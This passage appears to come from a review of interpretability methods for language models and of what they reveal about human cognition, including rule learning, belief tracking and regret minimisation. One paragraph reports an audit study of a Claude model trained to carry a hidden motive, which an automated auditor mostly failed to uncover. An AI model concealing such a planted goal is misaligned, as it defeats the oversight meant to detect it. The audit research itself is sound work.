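Neuroscientists had already asked how far such methods can be trusted. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s chip while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had perfect recordings, and engineers knew how the chip worked.

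Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and found some that only Donkey Kong needed. These transistors were probably part of some basic operation, such as addition, that only this game happened to need at that point. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might conclude that the disabled part was specialized for the game. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the chip without explaining how it processes information.

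Their study gives reason for caution about activation patching and about naming a feature after whatever activates it. It raises less concern about causal abstraction, because a researcher who suspected that some of the transistors added numbers could swap values between two sums and check whether the chip gave the predicted totals. The researcher would still have to think of addition as a hypothesis and rule out other procedures that pass the same test.

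### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether interpretability tests single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. Two procedures for computing XOR can use different intermediate steps and still always give the same answers. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

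The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also used causal abstraction to test two candidate algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

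The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Stricter tests might also help, such as requiring evidence that the parts left out of a circuit make no difference. Networks that learned several tasks had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, so LLMs might be less ambiguous than a network that computes only XOR. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show that it does.

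Psychologists who want to know which procedure an LLM shares with people have to choose between explanations, but they may not have to narrow 45,000 down to one. Many of the explanations may not differ on the one point that matters, such as whether the network ever checks that both inputs are 1.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Causal abstraction depends on how researchers translate a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers can use any translation, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm counts as a description of every network that does the task. Roughly, this is because each input leaves a different pattern of activations. An unrestricted translation can recover the input from that pattern, run the algorithm itself, and produce new activations that lead to the required answer.

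They demonstrated the problem with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested starts by working out the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently complicated translation, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random parameters. Those models had learned nothing, so the procedure must have come from the translation.

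The philosopher John Searle raised a similar problem in the 1990s, arguing that if any mapping counts, the molecules in a wall could be running a word processor. The usual remedy is to limit which mappings count. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, such as rotations, the algorithm fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and the fit improved roughly as the model learned the task. Geiger and colleagues add that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained LLM that represents a causal variable of this kind non-linearly, although some small networks do.

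Sutter and colleagues still have some doubts about linear translations, because one sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, which suggests that the translation had learned part of the task too. They found that a complicated translation failed on names it had not seen during fitting. Researchers can therefore require that a translation be simple, work on new test items and do much worse on an untrained copy of the network. An explanation that meets all three requirements may still be one of several, but it is unlikely to be an artifact of the translation.

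### Simple features and difficult searches

A network may rely equally on two features but represent one much more strongly. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue that networks tend to represent simple features much more strongly than complicated ones, even when they compute both equally accurately.

Suppose a simple feature and a complicated one are each +1 or −1 at random, and the network answers "yes" when they agree. Its activations represent the simple feature at strength 3 and the complicated one at strength 1, in separate directions. The variances are 9 and 1, so a description of the simple feature alone explains 90% of the variance. But someone who knows only that feature can predict the network's answers no better than by tossing a coin.

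This bias affects all methods judged by how much variance they explain, including sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and many comparisons with brain activity. Causal interventions help because swapping the complicated feature changes the network's answer even if the network represents that feature weakly. But researchers have to suspect that the feature exists before they can swap it.

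Researchers can't test every subset of a large model's parts to find its circuits, the subsets that produce particular behaviors. A network with 30 parts has about a billion subsets, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable, meaning no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Accepting approximate answers does not generally help.

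These proofs concern the worst cases, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest searches that are feasible. Méloux and colleagues note that most researchers test components one at a time. This is fast, but it can miss parts that matter only in combination, such as the pair of activations that must both be restored before the answer changes.

### How much can researchers explain in 2026?

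Researchers have no accepted figure for how much of a large model's behaviour they can explain. The natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations at a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. As the example of the two features shows, explaining a high share of the variance may still leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

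In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported that the resulting attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs covered only part of the model's computation. In related work on a smaller model, the best replacement model, a more interpretable stand-in for the original, chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Attribution graphs therefore include correction terms that make the outputs agree, but nobody can interpret those terms.

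Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more practical test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor then tried to discover the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder clearly helped, but the auditor still failed to find the planted motive in most attempts.

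The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each set of activations it describes. This takes so much computation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, though the text of a psychology experiment is usually much shorter.

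## What has looking inside language models taught about cognition?

Researchers have looked inside LLMs to study how they apply abstract rules, keep track of characters' beliefs, learn from rewards and handle grammar. To learn about people from such a study, a psychologist has to infer first that the proposed mechanism is in the model, and then that people use something like it. Researchers can test the first inference by changing the model's activations, but no experiment on a model can establish the second by itself. Most of the studies so far give good evidence for the first inference and little or none for the second.

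### Abstract rules, stage by stage

Someone who reads "hat pen hat" and "cup dog cup" can complete "box key" with "box". The rule, ABA, doesn't depend on what the words mean. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants can learn such rules, and argued that this requires symbols, mental variables like A and B that can stand for anything. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a neural network could learn such rules without built-in machinery for symbols.

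In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave problems of this kind to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each problem had two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB (as in "hat pen pen"), and an unfinished third. The words were random, so associations between them could not help. The model got 95% of the problems right.

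The researchers then looked for the mechanism among the model's 5,120 attention heads. Each attention layer contains many heads, which carry out the attention operation in parallel with different parameters. Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve the problem in sequence.

The first group, in early layers, works on the last word of each complete example. In "hat pen hat", these heads connect the second "hat" to the first and pass on the position of the match instead of the word itself. The resulting activation represents the last word as an A, whereas in "hat pen pen" it would represent it as a B. The second group, in the middle layers, carries this information from the complete examples to the end of the prompt, where it becomes a prediction that the next word will be an A. The third group, in later layers, finds the A in the unfinished example, "box", and makes it more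 probable as the next word.

The test of this account was a clever use of activation patching. Here are two prompts, shortened to one complete example each:

hat pen hat, box key (answer: box)

pen hat hat, key box (answer: box)

The first prompt follows ABA and the second ABB, but both examples end in "hat" and both answers are "box". Suppose researchers copy the activation at the final "hat" from the second prompt into the first. If the activation represents only the word, the answer should not change. If it represents the variable B, the model should now apply ABB to the first prompt and answer "key", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching the first two groups of heads shifted the model towards "key". As the account predicts, patching the last group instead affected the answer when the researchers kept the rule and swapped the words.

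Yang and colleagues also disabled heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. For each group, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to do as much damage. Each of these experiments used only 20 prompts, but the first inference looks sound because the mechanism predicts an otherwise inexplicable answer.

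The second inference is much less secure. The model's variables were not perfectly abstract, because the activations kept some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues note that people's reasoning also depends on what they are reasoning about, and suggest that the brain may process symbols in a similarly approximate way. They offer no human data and leave the question to future work.

### Does the same task always produce the same mechanism?

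If every network that learned these rules developed the same three stages, it would be more plausible that brains have them too. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. To check for abstract variables, they replaced the average activation for an A with the average for a B, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. They measured this when each network first reached 95% accuracy.

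| Words in the training vocabulary | Rules to learn | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

The networks with 100 words and two rules already solved new problems correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal that they lacked the mechanism. They developed it only after much more training. Network design mattered far less than the variety of the data. Even a network without attention reached 100% in all five training runs.

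This result counts against the claim that abstract variables require innate machinery. It is weaker evidence about infants, because the networks needed far more practice than a baby gets in an experiment. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, networks trained on 200 different problems showed almost no effect, and the effect was complete only in networks trained on 100,000.

The small networks also reproduced only the first of the three stages. In place of the other two groups of heads, their later layers gradually rotated the activations until the correct word lay in the directions from which the network reads its output. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules would produce the missing stages, but for now the large model and the small ones seem to do the later part of the task differently. If two networks of the same general design can differ this much, psychologists have little reason to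 assume that the brain does it the way Llama does.

### Do people use it?

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) compared 25 people with eight LLMs on longer patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. The three largest models scored between 75% and 82%, and people averaged 83%. The researchers also recorded people's brain activity using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp. Patterns that produced similar EEG responses in people also tended to produce similar activations in the models (p = 0.010), though the researchers say this does not establish that people and models share a reasoning mechanism.

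In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) then asked whether the heads that resemble the EEG recordings are the ones that solve the problem. In 17 models, they ranked the heads in several ways, disabled heads starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the damage with the damage from disabling random heads.

| Heads disabled first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads disabled at that point |
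|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the correct answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Those that best represent the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Those most similar to the EEG recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Within each model, a head's similarity to the EEG recordings was almost uncorrelated with its contribution to the answer (0.017 on average). Some of the brain-like heads attended to the odd one out in each pattern, which is also where people looked. But disabling heads of this kind did less harm than disabling heads at random.

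The heads at the top of the table are of a type that Yang and colleagues had also measured, and in Llama 3 the scores for that type had a correlation of 0.82 with scores for the middle stage of the three-stage account. So the heads that predict the next variable are probably not especially brain-like. This counts against the idea that people use the same mechanism, but not decisively, because the comparison rests on average responses to eight patterns, which give only 28 pairs, and scalp electrodes could easily miss the relevant computation. Pinier and colleagues show that the parts of a model that match the brain can differ from the parts that have a causal role in the task, so evidence of one does not establish the other.

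### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Two groups have studied how LLMs answer questions about false-belief stories, in which a character doesn't see an object being moved and so believes it is still in its old place.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers found that the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, it first identifies the answer as the second drink and only later retrieves the word "coffee".

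They tested this with another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Copying the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". The copied activations evidently encoded "the first drink" rather than a particular drink. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". The result is strong evidence about the model because "beer", like "key" in the earlier experiment, was the answer to neither story. Prakash and colleagues did not test people, and they caution against reading human-like cognition into the result.

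Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to similar stories about outdated photographs. The standard interpretation is that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds.

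One study tested the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on three versions of the same problem. In the belief task, a character looks away while an object moves. In the photograph task, a photograph shows where the object used to be. In the code task, a copy of a Python list keeps an old value after the original changes. Largely the same attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, detected the mismatch between the old state and the current one in all three tasks. Across the whole model, the heads' effects in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task and at 0.87 with those in the code task.

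In a more demanding test, the researchers measured how these heads' activations differed between outdated and accurate photographs, and added that difference while the model read belief stories. Adding it shifted the scores for the two possible answers by 23.2, slightly more than the 20.9 from a difference measured on belief stories. The difference from Python code shifted them by 15.6. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On the code task, for instance, the belief difference had 36% of the effect of the code difference.

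Looking inside the model has therefore produced evidence against a shared mechanism, at least on the standard interpretation of the brain scans. That interpretation is disputed, and Sahin and colleagues accept that the model may also have some mechanisms specific to beliefs. The result also shows that a system can succeed on false-belief stories largely by detecting that a record is out of date, although psychologists have long treated such success as evidence that someone understands other minds.

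### Memory and reward

The human side of the comparison is more quantitative in research on memory. When people recall a list in any order, they tend to follow one word with another that was close to it on the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, a well-known theory of human memory, explains this with a mental context that changes gradually:

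new context = ρ × old context + β × contribution of the current word

With β = 0.7 and ρ = 0.71, the current word has a weight of 0.70 in the context, the word before it 0.50 and the one before that 0.35. Neighbouring words therefore share much of their context, so recalling one helps bring back the others.

LLMs contain induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before. If a text includes "light cat table" and "cat" comes up again, an induction head makes "table" more probable. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) showed that the equations of a model of human episodic memory can be rewritten as a pair of attention heads that continues sequences in this way. They then fitted the memory model to the attention patterns of heads in 12 LLMs. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11,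 compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of the model's parameter β were in a similar range to those from earlier studies of human recall.

Disabling the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model made most of the LLMs worse at using earlier text than disabling random heads did. But Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of those heads may be responsible, and that it's unclear whether large LLMs carry out the steps of the memory model at all. The first inference is therefore weaker here than for abstract rules. The human comparison is also a weak test, because it matches the range of a fitted parameter and compares which words people recall with where the models' attention goes. The direction of the effect might be a better test, because people sometimes jump backwards through a list. *Temporal Dependencies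 in In-Context Learning* (2026) considers whether LLMs favour only the next word.

For learning from reward, psychologists already had a detailed theory. The slot machine model updates a value by the surprise, r − Q. Temporal difference learning extends this to choices that pay off later:

error = reward now + γ × best value available next − old value

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. Suppose a choice gives no immediate reward but leads to a place where the best option is worth 0.8. If γ is 0.9 and the old value of the choice was 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the value rises before any reward arrives. Neuroscientists have linked such errors to dopamine in several species.

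Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 play 100 sessions of a simple two-step game, each with 30 rounds. A learning model that takes future rewards into account described Llama's choices better than one that considers only immediate rewards. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look for a feature that tracks the first learning model's prediction error, and the best match had a correlation of 0.58. That alone would be weak evidence, since they picked it from many features. But when they set this feature to zero, Llama played significantly worse and its choices looked less like those of the learning model. Removing the least related feature did not make its choices look less like the learning model's.

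They found similar features in a task without rewards, in which the model predicted the next item in a random walk around a network of items. Removing one feature reduced its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. That is a substantial drop, because each item had about four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time.

These results weaken one argument against Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues did not credit it with gradual learning because its parameters stay fixed during a session. Llama 3's parameters were also fixed, yet it seems to have computed learning errors in its activations. Centaur is built on a close relative of that model, so it may do the same.

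Demircan and colleagues compared the model with learning algorithms, not with human or animal data, so their study relates to people only by analogy with the research on dopamine. Temporal difference learning is an efficient solution to a common problem, so evolution and training on text could have produced it independently.

*Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of the realisation effect, shows why it matters that Demircan and colleagues removed the feature. The effect is that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. The researchers could read from an LLM's activations which kind of outcome a prompt described, but pushing the activations in the corresponding direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took. They therefore had not yet found a mechanism in the model to compare with people's.

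### Sentences with something missing

In "I wonder who the man liked", the verb "liked" has no object after it because its object, "who", comes earlier in the sentence. Linguists call "who" the filler and the missing object the gap. The same relation appears in sentences that look different, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". According to many theories of grammar, these sentences share an underlying structure.

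In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked for such a structure in Pythia, a family of open models. After "I wonder who the man liked" the sentence can end, but after "I wonder if the man liked" it needs a word such as "him". The researchers searched for a single direction in the activations that carries this difference. They then took the value along that direction from a sentence with a gap and inserted it into a sentence without one, to see whether the model would end that sentence early.

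A direction learned from some constructions also worked on others. Across seven types of sentence, the transfer was significantly stronger than in two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. This supports the linguists' view, at least for the model. But standard theories do not predict some of the other results. Transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people or both were about things. It also tended to run from common constructions to rarer ones, as if the model had learned to handle questions and then reused that mechanism for sentences such as "Who the man liked was the boy".

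Boguraev and colleagues say that their findings cannot settle how people process these sentences. An experiment could test whether readers show the same asymmetry, since reading one sentence often makes a similar one easier to process. If people reuse mechanisms as the model does, reading a common question should help them process a rare construction more than reading the rare construction helps them process the question.

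### Is a mechanism useful without a human test?

Some researchers think a mechanism found in a model is valuable as proof of what is possible. Leshinskaya and Webb, in *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, say that LLMs offer a chance to learn how neural networks could "even in principle" achieve abilities that seem to need structured representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, is more cautious and treats such findings as evidence about how particular models work, not as proof of a human-like cognitive architecture.

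These positions are compatible. Showing that something is possible is more valuable if people had doubted it. The work on abstract rules is valuable for this reason, because prominent psychologists had argued that networks would need innate symbols. The work on false beliefs is also valuable because it shows that a system can pass a famous test without relying mainly on mechanisms for understanding minds. Few people doubted that a network could learn from prediction errors, so the study of that kind of learning needs human data more than the others do.

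Lin suggests that causal experiments on a model, together with human-like behaviour, can provide converging evidence of shared principles, which is reasonable if the behaviour is specific enough. Some researchers have begun to connect models' internals directly to human data. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) tested 20 models in six domains and found that changes from layer to layer helped predict measures of human processing, beyond what the models' final outputs could predict. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses statistical models to relate people's everyday reasoning to attention heads that respond to content and others that respond to abstract structure. Both results are correlations, so the same objection applies to them as to other matches between models and people.

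A better test would start from a peculiarity of the mechanism. In Llama 3, for example, the variables keep traces of particular words. Researchers could find which words make the model's A and B hardest to tell apart, then test whether people make more mistakes on ABA problems that contain those words. If people's symbols were perfectly abstract, the choice of words should make no difference.

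## Can an opaque model help find a transparent theory?

Psychologists can learn from an opaque model without looking inside it. If the model accurately predicts people's choices where a theory fails, the theory must be missing something. The psychologist works out what is missing, adds it to the theory, and repeats the comparison until the theory predicts as well as the model. Because the model is never offered as the explanation, it matters much less that nobody understands it.

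### Scientific regret minimisation

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) turned this idea into a procedure. A researcher trains a flexible model, such as a neural network, on a large set of choices and fits a simple, readable model to the same choices. The simple model's "regret" is its avoidable errors, the choices it predicted badly but the flexible model predicted well. The researcher works out what these choices have in common, adds it to the simple model, and repeats the process.

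Suppose Anna is playing slot machines A and B. The two-equation learning model and a network each give a probability for the choice she then makes. The regret is the learning model's surprisal (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave) minus the network's.

| What had just happened | Anna's choice | Simple model | Network | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A won once | A | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
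| A lost twice in a row | B | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A won five times in a row | B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The simple model did worst on the third choice, and a researcher who compared it only with the data would start there. But the network did almost as badly, so Anna may just have pressed the wrong key. The second choice has the largest regret. If other high-regret choices also follow two losses in a row, the researcher can add a term to the choice equation:

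probability of choosing B = 1/(1 + exp(−b(QB − QA) − c))

Here c is 2 after two straight losses on A and 0 otherwise. This raises the second probability from 0.55 to 0.90 and leaves the other two unchanged. The next round starts from the remaining regret.

The procedure makes sense only if the network is a better guide to people's tendencies than the raw data. Let f be the true tendency, g the simple model's prediction and f̂ the network's. Agrawal and colleagues show that the average squared gap between the simple model and the data is

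(f − g)² + noise

and that the average squared gap between the simple model and the network is

(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²

They recommend using the network once the last two terms add up to less than the noise. Nobody knows f in practice, so they waited until the network predicted better than the simple model.

This condition can hold even when the network is useless. Suppose Anna's true probability of choosing A in some situation is 0.8 and both models give 0.5. The two extra terms come to 2 × 0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.09 = −0.09, which is less than any amount of noise. But because the models agree, the researcher sees no regret and learns nothing, since the procedure cannot find a pattern that neither model captures.

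Agrawal and colleagues tried it on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose which of two groups a driverless car should kill. Their simple model added up a value for each character on a side, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. It subtracted one penalty if saving that side meant swerving, and another if the pedestrians were crossing illegally.

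The simple model's largest error against the data was on a dilemma between four people and four animals. The data recorded 99.4% of 649 participants choosing to kill the people, whereas the simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% looks like a fault in the data. The simple model differed most from the network when a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally. Most participants saved the person, but in the simple model the two penalties outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers therefore added a rule that favours people over animals regardless of who is breaking the law.

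After four rounds, the readable model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. In the first round, the researchers noticed two contrasts among the regrets, people against animals and young against old. The Moral Machine's designers had built the dilemmas around these and four others, so the researchers added all six to the model. That round was therefore less of a discovery than the later ones, which found subtler patterns that nobody had designed into the experiment.

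### Centaur and the four experts

Training a network for this purpose normally takes a very large dataset. Binz and colleagues realised that Centaur, their LLM fine-tuned on psychology experiments, could provide the predictions for a small dataset. They chose an experiment in which people decide which of two products is better. Four experts approve or disapprove of each product, and participants know that the experts are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable, respectively.

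The original study considered three strategies. Each one gives a product points for every approval and favours the product with more points.

| Strategy | Points for approval by each expert, from most to least reliable |
|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

Take-the-best amounts to following the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other, because each number is larger than all the later ones combined.

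Binz and colleagues first asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. One of its answers was that people count approvals and use the best expert's rating only to break a tie. This rule fitted better than the three original strategies but worse than Centaur. The researchers then inspected the ten choices with the greatest regret. In these, participants had picked the product with fewer approvals when a more reliable expert approved of it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend:

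value = s × take-the-best points + (1 − s) × equal-weighting points

where s is a number between 0 and 1, fitted to each person. Suppose only the best expert approves of product A, and only the two least reliable experts approve of product B. Counting approvals favours B by 2 to 1. If s is 0.7, A is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1 and B is worth 0.7 × 0.375 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.86, so the blend slightly favours A.

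They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice a model's total surprisal plus 2 for every fitted parameter. Lower scores are better. The tie-breaking rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the blend 71.7. The rule's score is puzzling because, if these are averages per participant, it is worse than guessing, which would score about 133 over the 96 choices each participant made. The evidence also comes from very few people, since the experiment had fewer than 100 participants and the researchers used only those held back from Centaur's training, normally one in ten.

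Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine heuristics instead of following a weighted-additive strategy. The equation does not support such a sharp contrast. Both parts of the blend are weighted sums, so the blend is one too. It gives the four experts weights of 1, 1 − 0.5s, 1 − 0.75s and 1 − 0.875s. If s is 0.3, these are 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74. The weighted-additive strategy, rescaled to start at 1, has weights of 1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67. The blend may fit better simply because it lets some people discount the weaker experts more steeply than others do. Someone who averages two heuristics and someone who trusts each expert to a different degree can fit the same equation, so we cannot tell from these choices which of them the participants resemble.

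In a follow-up, *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) replaced the human researcher with another LLM, Qwen3. They gave it the code of a simple model and a list of the choices that Centaur predicted better, and had it rewrite the code. They ran this process ten times starting from each of the three strategies, with five rounds per run. The resulting programs had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best scored 71.7. AIC penalises a program for its fitted parameters but not for the number of other programs the researchers tried, so the best of 30 runs probably looks better than it is.

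### Theories written as code

An LLM can also propose cognitive models without a black box to compare them with. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes one such method, Guided generation of Computational Cognitive Models (GeCCo), in which an LLM writes models as Python functions and revises them after seeing how well they predict. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, report that GeCCo's models often matched or beat established ones in decision-making, learning, planning and working memory. They also warn that easier formalisation could produce many models that look rigorous but contain little theory.

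Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, searched more widely with an evolutionary algorithm, in which an LLM repeatedly modifies programs and the more successful ones are more likely to be modified again. Using data from people, rats and fruit flies learning from rewards, the algorithm found programs that predicted each species' choices better than the best handmade model for that species.

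In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team extended this work to five datasets, adding monkeys and a second task for rats. They split the search into two stages. In the first, they selected programs only for accuracy. The best programs predicted about as well as recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one trial to the next, but they were long, repetitive and hard to follow. In the second, they simplified these programs while keeping a set share of their advantage over the handmade models. Of the 58 programs from the two stages, 54 predicted choices significantly better than the handmade models. The researchers found the simplest programs easy to understand, but often could not fully understand the most accurate of the simplified ones.

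They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, an estimate of how hard a program is to understand:

effort = N log₂(n₁ + n₂) × (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂)

Operators are symbols such as + and =, and operands are the quantities they act on. The program has n₁ different operators and n₂ different operands. Operands appear N₂ times, and operators and operands together appear N times. Leaving aside the brackets, the learning equation Q = Q + a(r − Q) has four different operators and three different operands, and its effort is 9 × log₂7 × 2 × 5/3, or about 84. The effort would be the same if a stood for room temperature, because the measure doesn't depend on what the symbols mean. It favours short programs, but people have to decide whether a short program makes psychological sense.

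Readers can misunderstand even a well-labelled program. In the human task, people chose among four keys that gave between 1 and 100 points. Kasenberg and colleagues at first thought that the programs updated the value of the chosen key gradually, as in the learning equation. When they automatically removed parts of the programs, they found that replacing the old value with the latest reward worked as well. The values of the other keys drifted towards a recent average of all rewards.

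Surprisingly, this predicts that a key's latest payout should encourage people to choose it again, but large earlier payouts should encourage them to switch. Under gradual learning, large earlier payouts should also encourage people to choose the key again. Suppose a key paid 80 points two plays ago and 50 on the last play. Its value is now 50, and the 80 affects only the average that pulls up the values of the other keys. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that the latest payout did encourage people to repeat a choice, while large earlier payouts encouraged them to switch.

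Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, tried to build some of this judgement into the search. Their system rejects programs with an invalid structure and deletes redundant parameters. Without the structure check, the programs tended to violate constraints on behaviour and had less consistent relationships with other measures of people's cognition. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses an opaque model's internal activations. It identifies situations in which an LLM predicts people's behaviour better than a standard model of the two-step task does. It then gives summaries of the LLM's activations in those situations to a second LLM, which proposes a mechanism that might explain the difference. This method combines regret minimisation with interpretability,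 and a comparison version that uses only behaviour can show whether the activations help.

### Networks small enough to read

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) made the predictor small enough to understand. They trained recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual mice, rats, monkeys and people, using eight datasets from six reward-learning tasks. For the animals, networks with one to four units outperformed more than 30 standard models and matched larger networks.

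If a network has one unit, its whole memory is one number, which the researchers convert into a preference:

L = ln(probability of A/probability of B)

L is the log-odds of choosing A, so a monkey with a 68% chance of choosing A has an L of 0.75. The researchers plotted how much L changes after a win or loss on either option, for every starting value of L. Those four curves describe everything the network does. In one monkey's network the curves were bent, which means the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

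A network with two units revealed another habit, in which the value of an unrewarded choice drifts towards the value of the alternative. Suppose a monkey values A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, then chooses A and gets no reward. In the two-equation model with a learning rate of 0.5, A's value falls halfway to zero, to 0.4, and the monkey should now prefer B. If A's value instead moves halfway to B's, it falls only to 0.7, and the monkey should still slightly prefer A. When the researchers added this drift to an ordinary learning model as a single readable rule, the model predicted nearly as well as the two-unit network.

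Human choices were harder to reduce in this way. The networks that fitted them best had 5 to 20 units, which is too many dimensions to plot. The researchers summarised these networks with linear approximations, which are easier to read but leave out some of what the networks do. Small networks also need more data than people usually provide. They needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each animal to beat the standard models. The researchers reduced this requirement by training a large network on everyone's data, then training a small network for each individual to imitate it.

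| Method | What the researchers started from | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Regret minimisation | An accurate predictor and a simple model | The simple model with a few added rules |
| LLM-written models | A description of the task and people's choices | Short functions, often built from familiar ideas |
| Evolutionary program search | Large datasets and a starting program | Many programs, from one page to too long to follow |
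| Tiny recurrent networks | Hundreds or thousands of choices per individual | A complete plot for one unit, and approximations for many |

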